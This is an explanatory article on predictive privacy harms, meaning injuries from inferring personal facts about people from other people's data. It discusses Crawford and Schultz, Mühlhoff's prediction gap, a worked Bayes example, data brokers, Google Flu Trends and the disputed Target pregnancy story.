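# Predictive privacy harms: why injuries from data-driven inferences are hard to foresee

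## How data about many people becomes a prediction about one

A predictive privacy harm is an injury that follows when a computer system infers something personal about someone who never disclosed it, such as a pregnancy, an illness, a political view or the likelihood of missing a loan payment. The term comes from Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz's *Big Data and Due Process* (2013). They argued that nobody can say in advance when "big data", the analysis of very large collections of records, will cause these harms.

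To predict something about one person, an organisation needs records about many other people, some statistics, and a few facts about that person. The conclusion it draws is an inference, which can be about something already true (she is pregnant) or something that may happen (he will default). Writers in this field often call both "predictions".

### Learning from many, applying to one

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2021), in *Predictive privacy*, splits the process into a phase that builds a model and a phase that uses it.

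To build a predictive model, an organisation assembles training data, which are records of people for whom it already knows the answer. A shop that wants to recognise pregnant customers has no list of pregnancies, but it can infer who was pregnant from later purchases of baby products, using months of loyalty card and credit card records. It can then compare what those customers bought earlier with what everybody else bought. The American chain Target did something like this, in a case that became public in 2012.

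Because software does the comparing, nobody has to guess beforehand which purchases matter. It is therefore useful to include every field on file, and unexpected signals turn up. Mühlhoff reports that the lender ZestFinance looked at how applicants used capital letters in an online form and how long they took to read the terms and conditions. People who run such systems have said they don't know why some of these signals correlate with credit risk.

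The product is a model: a mathematical rule that takes in facts about a person and returns an estimate of a fact that is missing from the file. Mühlhoff writes it like this:

P_W : D_i ↦ A_i

W is the training data, D_i is what the organisation can see about person i, and A_i is what it wants to know. In the shop, D_i is a history of purchases and A_i is the chance that the customer is pregnant. The estimate for person i depends on data about everyone in W, and person i need not be among them.

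To use the finished model, the organisation needs only D_i, which Mühlhoff calls proxy data because it stands in for the missing fact. It runs the model on this data, gets a probability, and bases a decision on it. By then it may have deleted the training records, or it may never have held them, since one company can sell a trained model to another. Removing names from the training records doesn't prevent the prediction, because the pattern links purchases to pregnancies and doesn't depend on names. So people who shared their shopping histories, perhaps on a promise of anonymity, make it possible to guess whether a woman is pregnant, even though she made no such agreement.

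### A shop with invented numbers

Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers, of whom 200 (2%) are pregnant; the numbers here are invented. The shop has found a buying pattern, say certain vitamins and plain soap, that appears in 60% of pregnant customers and 3% of the others.

| | Shows the pattern | Does not show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not pregnant | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
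| Total | 414 | 9,586 | 10,000 |

Now a customer shows the pattern. How likely is she to be pregnant? It is tempting to answer 60%, but that is the share of pregnant customers who show the pattern, and the question runs the other way. Of the 414 customers who show it, 120 are pregnant, and 120 divided by 414 is about 29%. The same sum in percentages is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

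(0.02 × 0.60) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 0.012 ÷ 0.0414 ≈ 0.29

The pattern is a strong signal, twenty times as common among pregnant customers as among the rest, and it raises the estimated chance of pregnancy from 2% to 29%. Still, 294 of the 414 flagged customers, about 71%, are not pregnant, because customers who aren't pregnant outnumber those who are by 49 to 1, and 3% of the larger group is more people than 60% of the smaller one. The shop also misses 80 pregnant customers. It learns a little about customers who don't show the pattern, whose estimated chance of being pregnant falls from 2% to about 0.8%.

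The same purchases can also lead to a different prediction if the shop compares the customer with a different group. Suppose the shop applies the same pattern only to an age group in which 10% are pregnant, and the 60% and 3% still hold. Then, of every 10,000 customers in that group, 600 pregnant customers and 270 others show the pattern, so a flagged customer is about 69% likely to be pregnant.

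With a 29% chance, the shop must still decide whether to put baby coupons in her envelope. Mühlhoff calls this jump, from a range of probabilities to one outcome that the organisation acts on, the "prediction gap". He considers it arguably the main ethical problem with these systems, because someone bets on one possibility and treats a person as if it were certain. The statistics don't determine which outcome to bet on. A shop that always went with the likelier answer would flag none of the 414, since 29% is less than half, while one that considered the low price of a stamp would flag them all. Current AI systems can draw inferences from far richer material than shopping baskets, including free text, but they produce many false alarms for the same reason when the trait is rare.

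### Data that people give, data that others observe, data that others infer

Not everything in a customer's file got there by the same route. The OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data*, from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a classification that the privacy specialist Martin Abrams drew up in 2014. People provide some data themselves, by filling in forms, paying bills or posting on social networks, and they are well aware of doing it. Organisations observe other data. A loyalty card does this with the holder's partial awareness, while a camera in the street, or software that times how long a reader pauses over one spot on a screen, does it with hardly any. Then there are data that organisations infer, such as credit scores or the risk of developing a disease, where awareness is low again. (Abrams has a separate class for simple sums like average spending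 per visit. The OECD folds it in with the inferences.)

In the invented shop, the customer provided her address when she applied for the loyalty card, the shop observed her purchases, and it inferred the 29%. She typed the address and has receipts for the purchases, but the 29% exists only on the shop's computers. The distinction also affects people's right to take their data from one company to another under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The EU's data protection authorities have read that right as covering provided and observed data but not inferred data.

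American privacy rules rely on a different category, personally identifiable information, or PII. NIST's *PII*, an entry in the US standards agency's glossary, collects definitions that cover information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, alone or together with other information "linked or linkable" to that person. Names and social security numbers qualify, and so do medical or employment details once they connect to someone. What counts depends on the circumstances. *Personally Identifiable Information (PII)*, a US government page, quotes White House guidance that requires agencies to assess case by case how likely it is that somebody could identify a person. A list of vitamins and soap fits thousands of shoppers, but it points to one of them when it is stored under a loyalty-card number. On this definition, the 29% also becomes PII as soon as the shop files it under her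 number, and before that there was no figure to classify.

Metadata ordinarily means data about data, such as the numbers, time and length of a phone call but not the conversation. Crawford and Schultz extend the term to predictive or aggregated findings drawn from original records, so the 29% would count as metadata in their sense. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2021)8* (2021) defines a profile as a set of data attributed to an individual that characterises a category of people or is intended to be applied to an individual, such as "expectant parent". A system can work without a profile, though. Mühlhoff points out that a model may go directly from proxy data to a yes or no, so the sensitive guess never appears as information that a person could read.

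### Data brokers

Much of the data behind these predictions passes between companies out of view of the people it describes. California law, as quoted in CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers*, defines a data broker as a business that knowingly collects personal information about consumers it has no direct relationship with and sells it to third parties. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Data Broker Registry* gives the example of a broker that buys a dating app's list of recent sign-ups and sells it to a gym looking for members. The people on the list have probably never heard of the broker.

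The best-known official study of data brokers is FTC (2014), for which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered nine brokers to hand over information about their business. Though now old, it found that they held billions of data elements covering nearly every American consumer. One broker alone had information on 1.4 billion transactions. Seven of the nine had shared data with another broker in the study, so a record could pass through several firms before anyone used it. The brokers also sold inferences, sorting people into groups by likely income, ethnicity, religion or health, including pregnancy. One group was labeled "Expectant parent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC calls for curbs on consumer data collection* (2014), in which Commissioner Julie Brill admitted that the agency knew little about how buyers used such groups.

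More than 500 data brokers had registered in California by August 2026, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*. Since August 1, they have had to collect and carry out California residents' deletion requests at least every 45 days. Deletion can remove the proxy data that a broker holds on one person, but a model already trained on many other people's records keeps working without hers.

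AI developers draw on the same supply of data. According to an OECD summary reposted by the librarian Gary Price (2025) in *Policy Paper*, they get training data from what people type into chatbots, activity on the developer's other services, donations, licences and brokers, open datasets, and scraping, which is the automated copying of web pages.

### Notice and choice

Most privacy rules derive from the Fair Information Practice Principles, a set of ideas that began with a 1973 US government report. The OECD then produced the first internationally agreed statement of core privacy principles, and its guidelines influenced national laws well beyond its member countries. In 1998 the FTC condensed the various codes into five principles in *Fair Information Practice Principles*.

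Notice means telling people who is collecting their data, what for, and who else will receive it. Choice means letting them opt in to or out of uses beyond the transaction at hand. Access lets people see and dispute the data an organisation holds about them. Integrity and security require the organisation to keep data accurate and safe. Enforcement and redress mean that someone checks compliance and people can get a wrong put right. Privacy lawyers call the practical core of these principles "notice and choice", in which the company says what it collects and treats the customer's agreement as permission.

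Early versions of the fair information practice principles also had substantive rules, including limits on what organisations could use data for, writes the law professor Fred Cate (2006) in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*. He argues that the principles shrank to narrow legal formalities, such as notice and choice, as the United States, Europe and others turned them into national law in the 1990s and 2000s. The remaining rules leave individuals to do most of the work of protecting their privacy. In *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, Alicia Solow-Niederman (2022) describes present-day privacy law as built around each person's control over her own information, which fits poorly with predictions about her based on other people's data.

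Access to her data, for instance, helps a customer more with an address than with a probability. If the address is out of date, she can tell the shop that she has moved. If she sees a 29% probability of pregnancy and isn't pregnant, it is hard to say what she should correct, because 29% is the right figure for the 414 people who shop as she does.

The timing of notice matters more. The FTC called notice the most fundamental of the five principles and said that choice, access and redress are meaningful only to people who have had it. It wanted consumers to have notice before a company collects any personal information from them, so the scheme applies at the moment of collection. A customer who signs up for a loyalty card after reading that the shop records purchases has agreed to the collection of the proxy data, D_i. Mühlhoff points out that this is not agreement to the collection of A_i.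 When she signs, the shop may not yet have a model, or know that buying vitamins and soap can indicate pregnancy.

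## Kate Crawford's critique of big data

Crawford's critique of big data predates the idea of predictive privacy harm. It began at an Oxford symposium in September 2011, where she and danah boyd, a social media researcher at Microsoft, presented *Six Provocations for Big Data* (2011). They challenged colleagues who were rushing to study the traces people leave online. The revised journal version, *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012), added a definition of big data.

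On that definition, big data is a cultural, technological and scholarly phenomenon with three parts. The technology is the computing power and algorithms that gather, link and compare large datasets. The analysis is the search for patterns in those datasets to support economic, social, technical or legal claims. The mythology is the widespread belief that large datasets offer a higher form of knowledge, with an "aura of truth, objectivity, and accuracy". Size matters less than the name suggests, since a collection of tweets on one topic can be far smaller than an old census. In the invented shop, the technology is the customer database, the analysis links vitamins to pregnancy, and the mythology leads a manager who reads "29%" to conclude that the customer is pregnant.

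### The case for correlation

boyd and Crawford were answering Chris Anderson, the editor of Wired magazine, who claimed in *The End of Theory* (2008) that the usual way of doing science was becoming obsolete. Scientists propose a model and then test it. With enough data, Anderson thought, they could skip the hypothesis, let algorithms find the patterns and stop there. He had some good examples. Google ranked web pages by the links pointing to them, with no view on why one page was better than another. The biologist Craig Venter had sequenced DNA from seawater and air and discovered thousands of unknown species of bacteria and other life, although he could say almost nothing about how they looked or lived.

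Kenneth Cukier, a journalist at The Economist, and Viktor Mayer-Schoenberger, an Oxford professor, made a more careful case in *The Rise of Big Data* (2013). They agreed that causes are worth knowing, but argued that causes are hard to find, that people tend to see them where there are none, and that many decisions can be made without them. The delivery company UPS put sensors on its vehicles to detect heat and vibration patterns that had preceded past breakdowns, so it could replace a part in time without knowing why it was failing. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger also thought researchers could often stop relying on samples. A poll of several hundred voters can describe a whole state, but it may include only a couple of university-educated, single Asian American women under 30. Having data on everyone, or "n = all", removes that problem.

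Their best example is from New York, where the city had 200 inspectors to handle 25,000 complaints a year about overcrowded buildings, which are more likely to burn. Analysts combined records on all 900,000 buildings, from tax liens to rodent complaints, and compared them with five years of fires. Buildings with permits for exterior brickwork turned out to have a lower risk of severe fire, which few people would have guessed. With the new method, the share of visits on which inspectors ordered occupants out rose from 13% to 70%. That improvement is hard to dispute, and it required no theory of fire. This is also an unusually safe use of prediction, because an inspector looks at the building before anyone has to leave it.

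### Six questions

boyd and Crawford's reply was that numbers do not speak for themselves. They asked first how big data changes what counts as knowledge. Henry Ford's assembly line changed the nature of work as well as the speed of making cars, and they expected research tools to have a similar effect. Twitter and Facebook had such poor archives and search functions that scholars mostly studied something recent, like an election or the end of a television series.

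They also distrusted claims that big data is objective. Before analysing social media posts, somebody has to "clean" the data by deciding what to count and what to ignore. A large enough dataset also contains meaningless patterns. David Leinweber had shown this with a strong correlation between the S&P 500, an American share index, and butter production in Bangladesh.

danah boyd and Kate Crawford also argued that bigger data are not always better. Some people on Twitter had several accounts, some accounts belonged to several people or to none, and 40% of active users signed in just to read. Most researchers could get only about 10% or 1% of public tweets, and they did not know how Twitter had picked them. Researchers cannot safely generalise from millions of tweets, even to other tweets, if they do not know how the sample was chosen.

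Data also lose meaning out of context. Phone records may show that a worker spends more time with colleagues than with a spouse. Someone who measures relationships by hours of contact would wrongly conclude that the worker is closer to the colleagues.

Their fifth point was that being able to get data does not make it ethical to use them. In 2006 a Harvard group began gathering the Facebook profiles of 1,700 students without their knowledge, and it later released the profiles as anonymous data. Other researchers soon found that they could de-anonymize parts of the data set.

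Access to big data is unequal. A sociologist employed by Facebook can study data that outsiders can neither see nor check. Outsiders who are given access may avoid awkward questions for fear of losing it.

### The people a dataset leaves out

Crawford took the argument to a wider public in 2013 with *The Hidden Biases in Big Data*, which she wrote for the Harvard Business Review after a talk on the same subject. According to Microsoft Research's *Exploring the Biases of Big Data*, her message was that people create and shape datasets, and that the biases they bring can matter as much as the data. In May 2013, Foreign Policy published her *Think Again*, which the Australian investment site InvestSMART reprinted in adapted form as *Who can we trust in the big-data future?*.

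In that essay she writes of "signal problems", where a dataset has little or no information about some people. Boston's Street Bump app, for example, used drivers' smartphones to detect potholes. Neighbourhoods with fewer smartphones, typically those with older and poorer residents, would send in less data, so a city that relied on the app could end up repairing the wrong streets. Boston's officials worked to correct the problem, but Crawford worried that less conscientious officials would not.

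More data would not help here. Suppose two districts have equal traffic and equally bad roads, but 40% of drivers run the app in one and 20% in the other. The first district will send about twice as many reports. With ten times as many drivers, the city would get a steadier estimate of the same wrong ratio. Data scientist Cathy O'Neil made a related complaint in a post on her blog mathbabe, *The rise of big data, big brother* (2013), arguing that "n = all" is never all. Even a count of everyone leaving every polling station omits the people who stayed at home.

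A woman who has always paid cash is missing from the shop's model in the same way. If she later signs up for a loyalty card, the shop will judge her by the habits of other customers, which may be quite different from hers.

### Google Flu Trends

Advocates and critics of big data both used the example of Google's flu tracking. In 2009 Google researchers reported in Nature that they could track flu across the United States from searches alone. They compared the 50 million most common search terms with past figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and settled on 45 terms. Harford (2014) recalls in *Big Data* that their estimates were only a day behind, while the CDC took a week or more to assemble reports from doctors. According to The Conference Board's *Google Flu Trends’ Failure Shows Good Data > Big Data* (2014), Mayer-Schoenberger and Cukier opened their best-selling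 book with this success.

In February 2013 Nature reported that Google Flu Trends was predicting more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC recorded. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and three colleagues found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from the CDC's own figures, already weeks old, would have been more accurate, with an average error of 0.311 over the test period compared with 0.486 for Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232.

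Lazer and his colleagues partly blame the original method. Google had 50 million candidate terms and only 1,152 data points to match, so some terms were bound to fit by accident. Searches about high school basketball, for example, tracked the flu because both rise in winter, and the developers removed such terms by hand. The remaining terms still partly tracked winter, and the model missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived out of season. Google revised the model that year.

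The later errors probably had another cause. Google said in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. These changes could have increased flu-related searches even if flu had not increased. Alarming news stories may also have led healthy people to search, but they could not account for more than two years of overestimates. In an essay passage reproduced in the blog post *four years after* (2014), Harford concludes more generally that people who do not know what lies behind a correlation cannot know what might break it. Google responded that it reviewed the model every year and had last updated it in October 2013, according to Scientific American's *Why Big Data Isn't Necessarily Better Data*.

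Google Flu Trends' estimates could at least be checked against CDC data. When a shop predicts which customers are pregnant, neither the shop nor the customers it misclassifies have a public record to check the predictions against.

### What the defenders replied

Anderson had quoted Peter Norvig, Google's research director, as saying that people could increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig denied saying this and called it silly. He wrote that Anderson later told him, "I was going for a reaction." Norvig argued that data are never free of theory. For example, if a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000 throws, a forecast of 51.3% for the next throw assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold makes no difference. Large datasets allow complicated models in fields such as human behaviour, where nobody will find a short equation.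 Flu Trends also relied on an assumption, that search habits would not change, which was false.

In *Critiquing Big Data*, Crawford, Miltner and Gray (2014) reject the claim that big data brings the "end of theory", because they consider big data a theory itself, a way of seeing the world. They find the mythology of big data on city billboards, at profitable conferences and in the phrase "big data science", which implies that the scientific method changes as datasets get larger. They were introducing a collection of articles, several by people who used big data in their daily work, and they said plainly that they were not rejecting big data wholesale.

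Some replies conceded less. Project DISCO's *Why Nobody Said Big Data Is Truth*, a technology industry blog post, called Crawford's targets straw men. It argued that statisticians have always known that data are biased, and that they get closer to the truth as they gather more. More data does reduce random error, but it would not correct the bias between the two districts in the pothole example. The post also held that people discriminate and data do not. That is true as far as it goes, but someone may still never hear of a credit offer because a company's software excluded her. The Economist, in April 2014, granted that biased data, contempt for theory and chance correlations were real problems, but said that they afflict all data analysis. In *Twitter*, a short reply to critics, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) agreed that the failings of Flu Trends are not inherent in the field.

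Misapplied theory can also lead to mistakes. The 2011 paper describes how Friendster, an early social network, heard of the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's finding that people can maintain only about 150 relationships. It capped friend lists at that number because it mistakenly believed that people were copying their existing social circles onto the site.

Later machine learning has supported the optimists' view of what large, messy collections can do. Current language models translate, write programs and hold conversations after training on enormous amounts of uneven text, with hardly any handwritten grammar rules. Norvig described them better than Anderson did, since engineers still choose the design, the text and the measure of success. Simply Statistics' *The Machines Learn But We Don't* (2017) criticised machine-learning models for teaching people nothing about the processes behind the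 data. That criticism still applies to systems that return only a score, but newer models can also write an explanation or a proof that people can check. boyd and Crawford's point about samples has held up better, because text scraped from the web comes from people who write there, and a larger scrape does not add the people who don't.

### From unreliable data to unforeseen harm

Much of this dispute is about whether big data is accurate, but a prediction can injure someone whether it is right or wrong. In *Think Again*, Crawford objects to flu estimates because they were wrong and to Target's pregnancy predictions because they could be right. Both objections apply to the invented shop's pattern, which is wrong about most of the customers it flags and reveals something private about the rest.

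The critique's points about context, reuse and access lead towards Crawford and Schultz's claim. A customer who buys vitamins for her sister leaves the same receipt as one who buys them for herself, so anyone who reads it years later has to guess who they were for. When the data is reused, there is no fixed limit on what people may try to guess from it. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger see it as an advantage that people who gather all the data "do not need to know beforehand what we plan to use it for". But that freedom also undermines any notice a shop gives when it collects the data. Metcalf and Crawford later wrote specifically about reused datasets.

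Collecting data first and finding a purpose for it later is also cheap. Crawford and colleagues cite an estimate that electronic monitoring costs 6.5 cents an hour per person, compared with $275 for a covert police pursuit. They add that data can reveal things about people that they themselves "cannot know or intend", and that it leaks through errors, hacks and whistleblowers. The Harvard students' profiles were easy to access, and boyd and Crawford ask whether the harm from such a breach happens at the time or perhaps twenty years later.

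The 2011 paper raises the question of whether such harms can be foreseen but offers little evidence for an answer. It has one case in which a harm surprised the people who caused it. Researchers who had noticed a correlation between self-injury and suicide prepared an educational programme to discourage self-injury, then stopped at once when they learned that it had led to more suicide attempts. The programme caused the injury, which had nothing to do with privacy. The case shows that careful people can fail to foresee a harm, which is weaker than showing that nobody could have foreseen it. Crawford went further with Schultz in 2013.

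Crawford's later work remains wary of data separated from their origins but deals less with forecasting harm. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which she co-wrote, proposed that the makers of a dataset document why they collected it, what it contains and which uses suit it. Her book *Atlas of AI* (2021) examines harms that can already be observed in the industry's mines, warehouses and low-paid labour. Its chapter on data returns to her earlier concern, opening with police mug shots that the US standards agency shares for testing face recognition without the consent of the people pictured. *Calculating Empires* (2023), a huge diagram she made with the artist Vladan Joler, moves further from prediction, tracing the ties between technology and power since 1500.

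## What a predictive privacy harm is

Crawford and Schultz coined the term "predictive privacy harm" but define it mostly by example. Their article appeared as a working paper in October 2013, and the Boston College Law Review published the final version in January 2014 (Crawford and Schultz, 2014). The working paper's abstract describes a risk of bias or discrimination that follows from "the inappropriate generation of personal data". Its introduction uses the term for actual injuries that come from data about a person's behaviour but don't quite fit the usual idea of an invasion of privacy.

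In a predictive privacy harm, the company makes the sensitive information itself. In Crawford and Schultz's main example, the retailer Target had no record showing that any customer was pregnant. It predicted a pregnancy from purchases and gave the customer's name to its marketing department, "manufacturing PII about her instead of collecting it directly". Because the customer hadn't disclosed the pregnancy, the privacy rules of the time didn't require Target to give notice or ask for consent. Crawford and Schultz consider the prediction just as sensitive as a collected fact, and hold that it can lead to harm whether it is right or wrong.

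### Housing, health and policing

The US Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing adverts that state a preference by race, religion, sex and similar traits. Enforcers can look for phrases such as "female renters preferred". Crawford and Schultz imagine a landlord who has an algorithm predict those traits, then shows a neutral advert only to the people he wants. Enforcers would find nothing wrong with the text. Crawford and Schultz doubted that the rest of the Act would catch the landlord, because they thought it required proof of intent. Their doubt was partly misplaced, since the Supreme Court held in a 2015 Texas case that the Act also covers practices with a discriminatory effect. They also report that companies were already sorting web users by predicted creditworthiness and not showing loan offers to those who scored badly.

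Crawford and Schultz's health example draws on the work of the law scholar Nicholas Terry. Someone who buys an e-book about surviving breast cancer, or likes a disease foundation's Facebook page, reveals something about her health. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, binds hospitals and insurers but not bookshops. A company can therefore build what Terry calls a surrogate profile of a person's "medical self" without seeing any medical records. Crawford and Schultz worry that an insurer could estimate from such data that a customer has a disease and refuse to cover her.

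Crawford and Schultz discuss software that marks "hot spots" for police patrols from the date, time, type and place of past crimes. The FBI stresses that no one "uses personal data". Crawford and Schultz argue that extra patrols produce extra arrests, which enter the crime data and attract more patrols, until living in a hot spot becomes a fact about the residents. This stretches the term "predictive privacy harm", since the software predicts nothing about any particular resident. Software designed by Jim Adler, a former privacy officer at the data company Intelius, is a better example. It predicts from very little data whether a given person will be a felon, and it flags some people wrongly. Adler said of engineers like himself that "it's not our job to figure out if it's right or not".

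Crawford and Schultz also cite the Maryland state police, who spied on activist groups for 19 months and absurdly classified 53 political activists, including two Catholic nuns, as terrorists. The injury was serious, but it was an older kind of harm that didn't require data about thousands of strangers.

### The Target story

Duhigg (2012) made Target's pregnancy prediction famous in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*. In 2002, two Target marketers asked a new statistician, Andrew Pole, whether he could tell that a customer was pregnant even if she didn't want the company to know. They wanted to reach women in the second trimester, before competitors learned of the baby from public birth records. Pole studied how shopping changed among women who had given their due dates in Target's baby-shower registry. He identified about 25 products, including unscented lotion and supplements such as zinc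 and magnesium, that let him give each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score and estimate her due date. He then scored every regular female shopper in the national database and got a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant.

About a year later, in Duhigg's account, a man walked into a Target store outside Minneapolis with coupons for baby clothes and cribs that the company had sent to his daughter, who was in high school. He asked whether Target was trying to encourage her to get pregnant. The manager apologised, and called a few days later to apologise again. The father was embarrassed because he had talked to his daughter and learned that she was due in August.

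Duhigg's source for this scene was an unnamed employee who, he wrote, took part in the conversation. When he sent Target a summary of his reporting, the company replied that almost all of his statements contained inaccurate information but declined to say which, so its reply is weak evidence against any particular part of the story. In *Target didn’t figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020), a blog post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the blogger asks how a reporter would have found the one employee who had such a conversation. The blogger thinks the anecdote is probably untrue but admits that nobody can know.

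The prediction model may also have had nothing to do with the coupons. Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, reports that Eric Siegel, who ran the 2010 conference where Pole described his project, thought the two were very likely unrelated. Duhigg wrote that after some women in a test mailing reacted badly, Target disguised its baby adverts by putting a lawn mower next to the diapers and wineglasses next to the infant clothes. A father should have noticed nothing odd in such a booklet, but this argument holds only if Target made the change before the father's visit, and Duhigg doesn't date it.

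Even if the model did choose the girl, one success is little evidence of how well it worked. The data analyst Kaiser Fung, whom Harford interviewed, pointed out that nobody hears about the women who got baby coupons and weren't pregnant. Fung suspected that Target mixed in other adverts because it knew many recipients weren't pregnant. The Minneapolis scene could also have happened without any prediction. If the invented shop sent baby coupons to all 10,000 of its customers, it would reach all 200 pregnant ones, and some of them might live with fathers who didn't know.

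Retellings have also embellished the story. Harford, though a sceptic, writes that Target worked out the girl's pregnancy from her purchases of unscented wipes and magnesium supplements, but Duhigg never says what she bought. Mühlhoff cites Duhigg for the claim that such models could recognise pregnant customers before the women themselves knew. Duhigg's article describes a search for women in their second trimester, most of whom would surely have known they were pregnant.

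Nobody has shown that the scene with the father didn't happen. If it didn't, the Target case is a weaker example of predictive privacy harm, because it includes nobody who was visibly harmed and no evidence that a guess about a pregnancy reached anyone outside Target whom the pregnant woman hadn't told. Crawford and Schultz write that Target's predictions resulted in "inappropriate and unauthorized disclosures", but without the father, the only disclosure left is to Target's own marketers.

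The evidence for the model doesn't depend on the anecdote about the father, because Pole described the project on stage and the talk was available on video. Siegel writes that he looked round for the audience's reaction and saw none. Perhaps the analysts there failed to see a harm, or perhaps most people see little harm in pregnancy prediction until somebody gets hurt. Without the anecdote, Crawford and Schultz would have to show that making the inference and using it to sell diapers is itself an injury.

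### Breaches, re-identification, aggregation and discrimination

If a thief copies the invented shop's customer file, the customers suffer a data breach. The thief gets what the shop already had, and better security could have stopped him. A prediction requires no theft, and the company that makes it may have obtained every record lawfully. In a second article, from 2023, Mühlhoff describes three threats that have dominated debates about data protection: intrusions like this theft since roughly 1960, re-identification since roughly 1990, and prediction since roughly 2010.

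His example of re-identification is the "anonymous" hospital data on about 135,000 state employees and their dependents that Massachusetts released to researchers in the 1990s. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched it with other information and found the medical records of the governor, William Weld. Those records already existed, whereas a prediction can produce a diagnosis that no doctor made, about someone who was never in the dataset, and the diagnosis can be wrong. Better anonymisation would have protected Weld, but it doesn't prevent predictions.

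The closest concept is aggregation, from the law professor Daniel Solove's taxonomy of privacy problems. Aggregation means combining scattered pieces of data about a person, which can reveal more than she expected when she gave up each piece. A broker does this by joining a woman's pharmacy receipts to her clinic appointments. Crawford and Schultz don't cleanly separate aggregation from predictive privacy harm, since they also discuss combining datasets. But a prediction depends on data about other people. The vitamins and plain soap on one customer's receipt mean nothing to a shop until it has compared thousands of other customers. Mühlhoff's definition requires that the prediction rest on "data of many other individuals".

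Discrimination overlaps with predictive privacy harm, and the abstract of the 2013 paper defines one in terms of the other. But either can occur alone. A landlord who turns away a family at the door discriminates without predicting anything, while a lender can refuse a man because of how he uses capital letters, which no anti-discrimination law protects. Mühlhoff adds that engineers can reduce a system's errors about a poorly represented group, but even an accurate system may steer loans and jobs away from people who already have less. He sees this unfairness as a political problem with no technical fix.

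### Predictive privacy and the prediction gap

Crawford and Schultz describe injuries, while Mühlhoff tries to state which of the person's interests is at stake. Under his 2021 definition, an organisation violates someone's predictive privacy if it uses many other people's data to predict sensitive information about her against her will or without her knowledge, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. The prediction need not be accurate, and no human has to see it.

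He defines "sensitive" broadly, to include scores that mean something only to the business. Otherwise an insurer could get around this definition by renaming "likelihood to develop cancer" as "insurance risk coefficient".

The concept relies on the prediction gap, the step from a statistic about a group to a claim about one person. In the 2023 article, Mühlhoff uses smoking as an example. Smoking and cancer are correlated in a population, and someone crosses the gap by betting that Alice, who smokes, is more likely to develop cancer.

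The first step is to say that Alice's risk is higher than a non-smoker's, which is still a statement about probability and something a doctor should tell her. The second is to refuse her life insurance, as if the cancer had already begun. The 2021 article mostly places the gap at the second step, but the Alice example places it at the first.

If the first step were wrong, much of medicine would be wrong too. The second step is harder to defend, but people constantly take it when they have to make decisions under uncertainty. Mühlhoff accepts that predictive privacy can't be an absolute right and that societies must weigh it against safety and other benefits. He suggests showing people the probabilities before anyone acts on them, and allowing a system to output "not predictable" instead of a prediction.

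Mühlhoff does not accept that accuracy makes a prediction legitimate. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", under which companies would have to justify the inferences they draw. Mühlhoff's standard is stricter. He thinks it is generally wrong to treat people on the basis of predictions, even reasonable ones. This position is hard to hold consistently. As he says, bank advisers judged borrowers by stereotype long before computers did, and giving up prediction wouldn't make the advisers fairer.

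His argument from scale is more persuasive. Once a company has a model, it can apply it to millions of people at almost no extra cost, so one firm's predictions can determine how a large part of a population is treated. In 2023 he therefore added a second definition, under which predictive privacy protects the community against the predictive capacities of large data processors.

### Four test cases

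The 2023 article also relaxed the earlier definition, which required a prediction to lead to a decision. Under the new definition, it is enough that the prediction "could result in unequal treatment". The table applies both definitions to four cases, assuming in each that the person didn't know about the prediction.

| Case | 2021 definition | 2023 definition | Is the person worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
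| A true inference that nobody acts on | No violation | Violation, if someone could act on it | Disputed |
| A false inference that costs someone a job | Violation | Violation | Yes |
| A job advert never shown | Violation | Violation | Perhaps, and she can't tell |
| A correct inference that helps | Unclear | Violation | No |

Suppose the shop's computer correctly marks a customer as pregnant and no one reads the record. In 2021 Mühlhoff deliberately left this case out to concentrate on systems with effects in the world. He cites the philosopher Rima Basu, who argues that people can be wronged by what others believe about them, but an unread database record is hardly a belief. The better reason to worry is that the record remains, and managers may later find a use for it. The unread inference is therefore a risk of harm, as Crawford and Schultz's abstract puts it.

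The lost job is clearly a harm, but less clearly a harm to privacy, because the employer learned nothing true about the applicant. Crawford and Schultz count it as a privacy harm because the employer still attached supposed personal information to her name and used it against her.

Someone who never sees a job advert can't complain, because she doesn't know it existed. An investigator couldn't say what she lost without knowing whether she would have applied and got the job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company withholds the advert from 1,000 qualified women, of whom 50 would have applied and five would have been hired. Five women have missed out on a job, but nobody can tell which five.

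A possible example of the helpful case is Facebook's announcement that it would use AI to identify suicidal users from their posts and alert the authorities when the danger was acute. Even if the inference is right and the user is saved, this is a violation under the 2023 wording, because Facebook has predicted something intimate about the user and treated them differently as a result. The 2021 definition refers only to decisions that "affect" well-being, which a rescue does, but Mühlhoff commented that he meant adverse decisions. An organisation can therefore violate predictive privacy without causing a predictive privacy harm, and may sometimes be right to do so.

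### What courts count as harm

In *Privacy Harms* (2022), Solove and his fellow law professor Danielle Citron define harm in privacy law generally as a setback that leaves people or society worse off. This is narrower than a privacy problem, which is any undesirable state of affairs. They sort harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. The lost job is an economic harm, and also a reputational one if the false label spreads. The Minneapolis story, if true, describes a psychological harm and perhaps harm to a family relationship.

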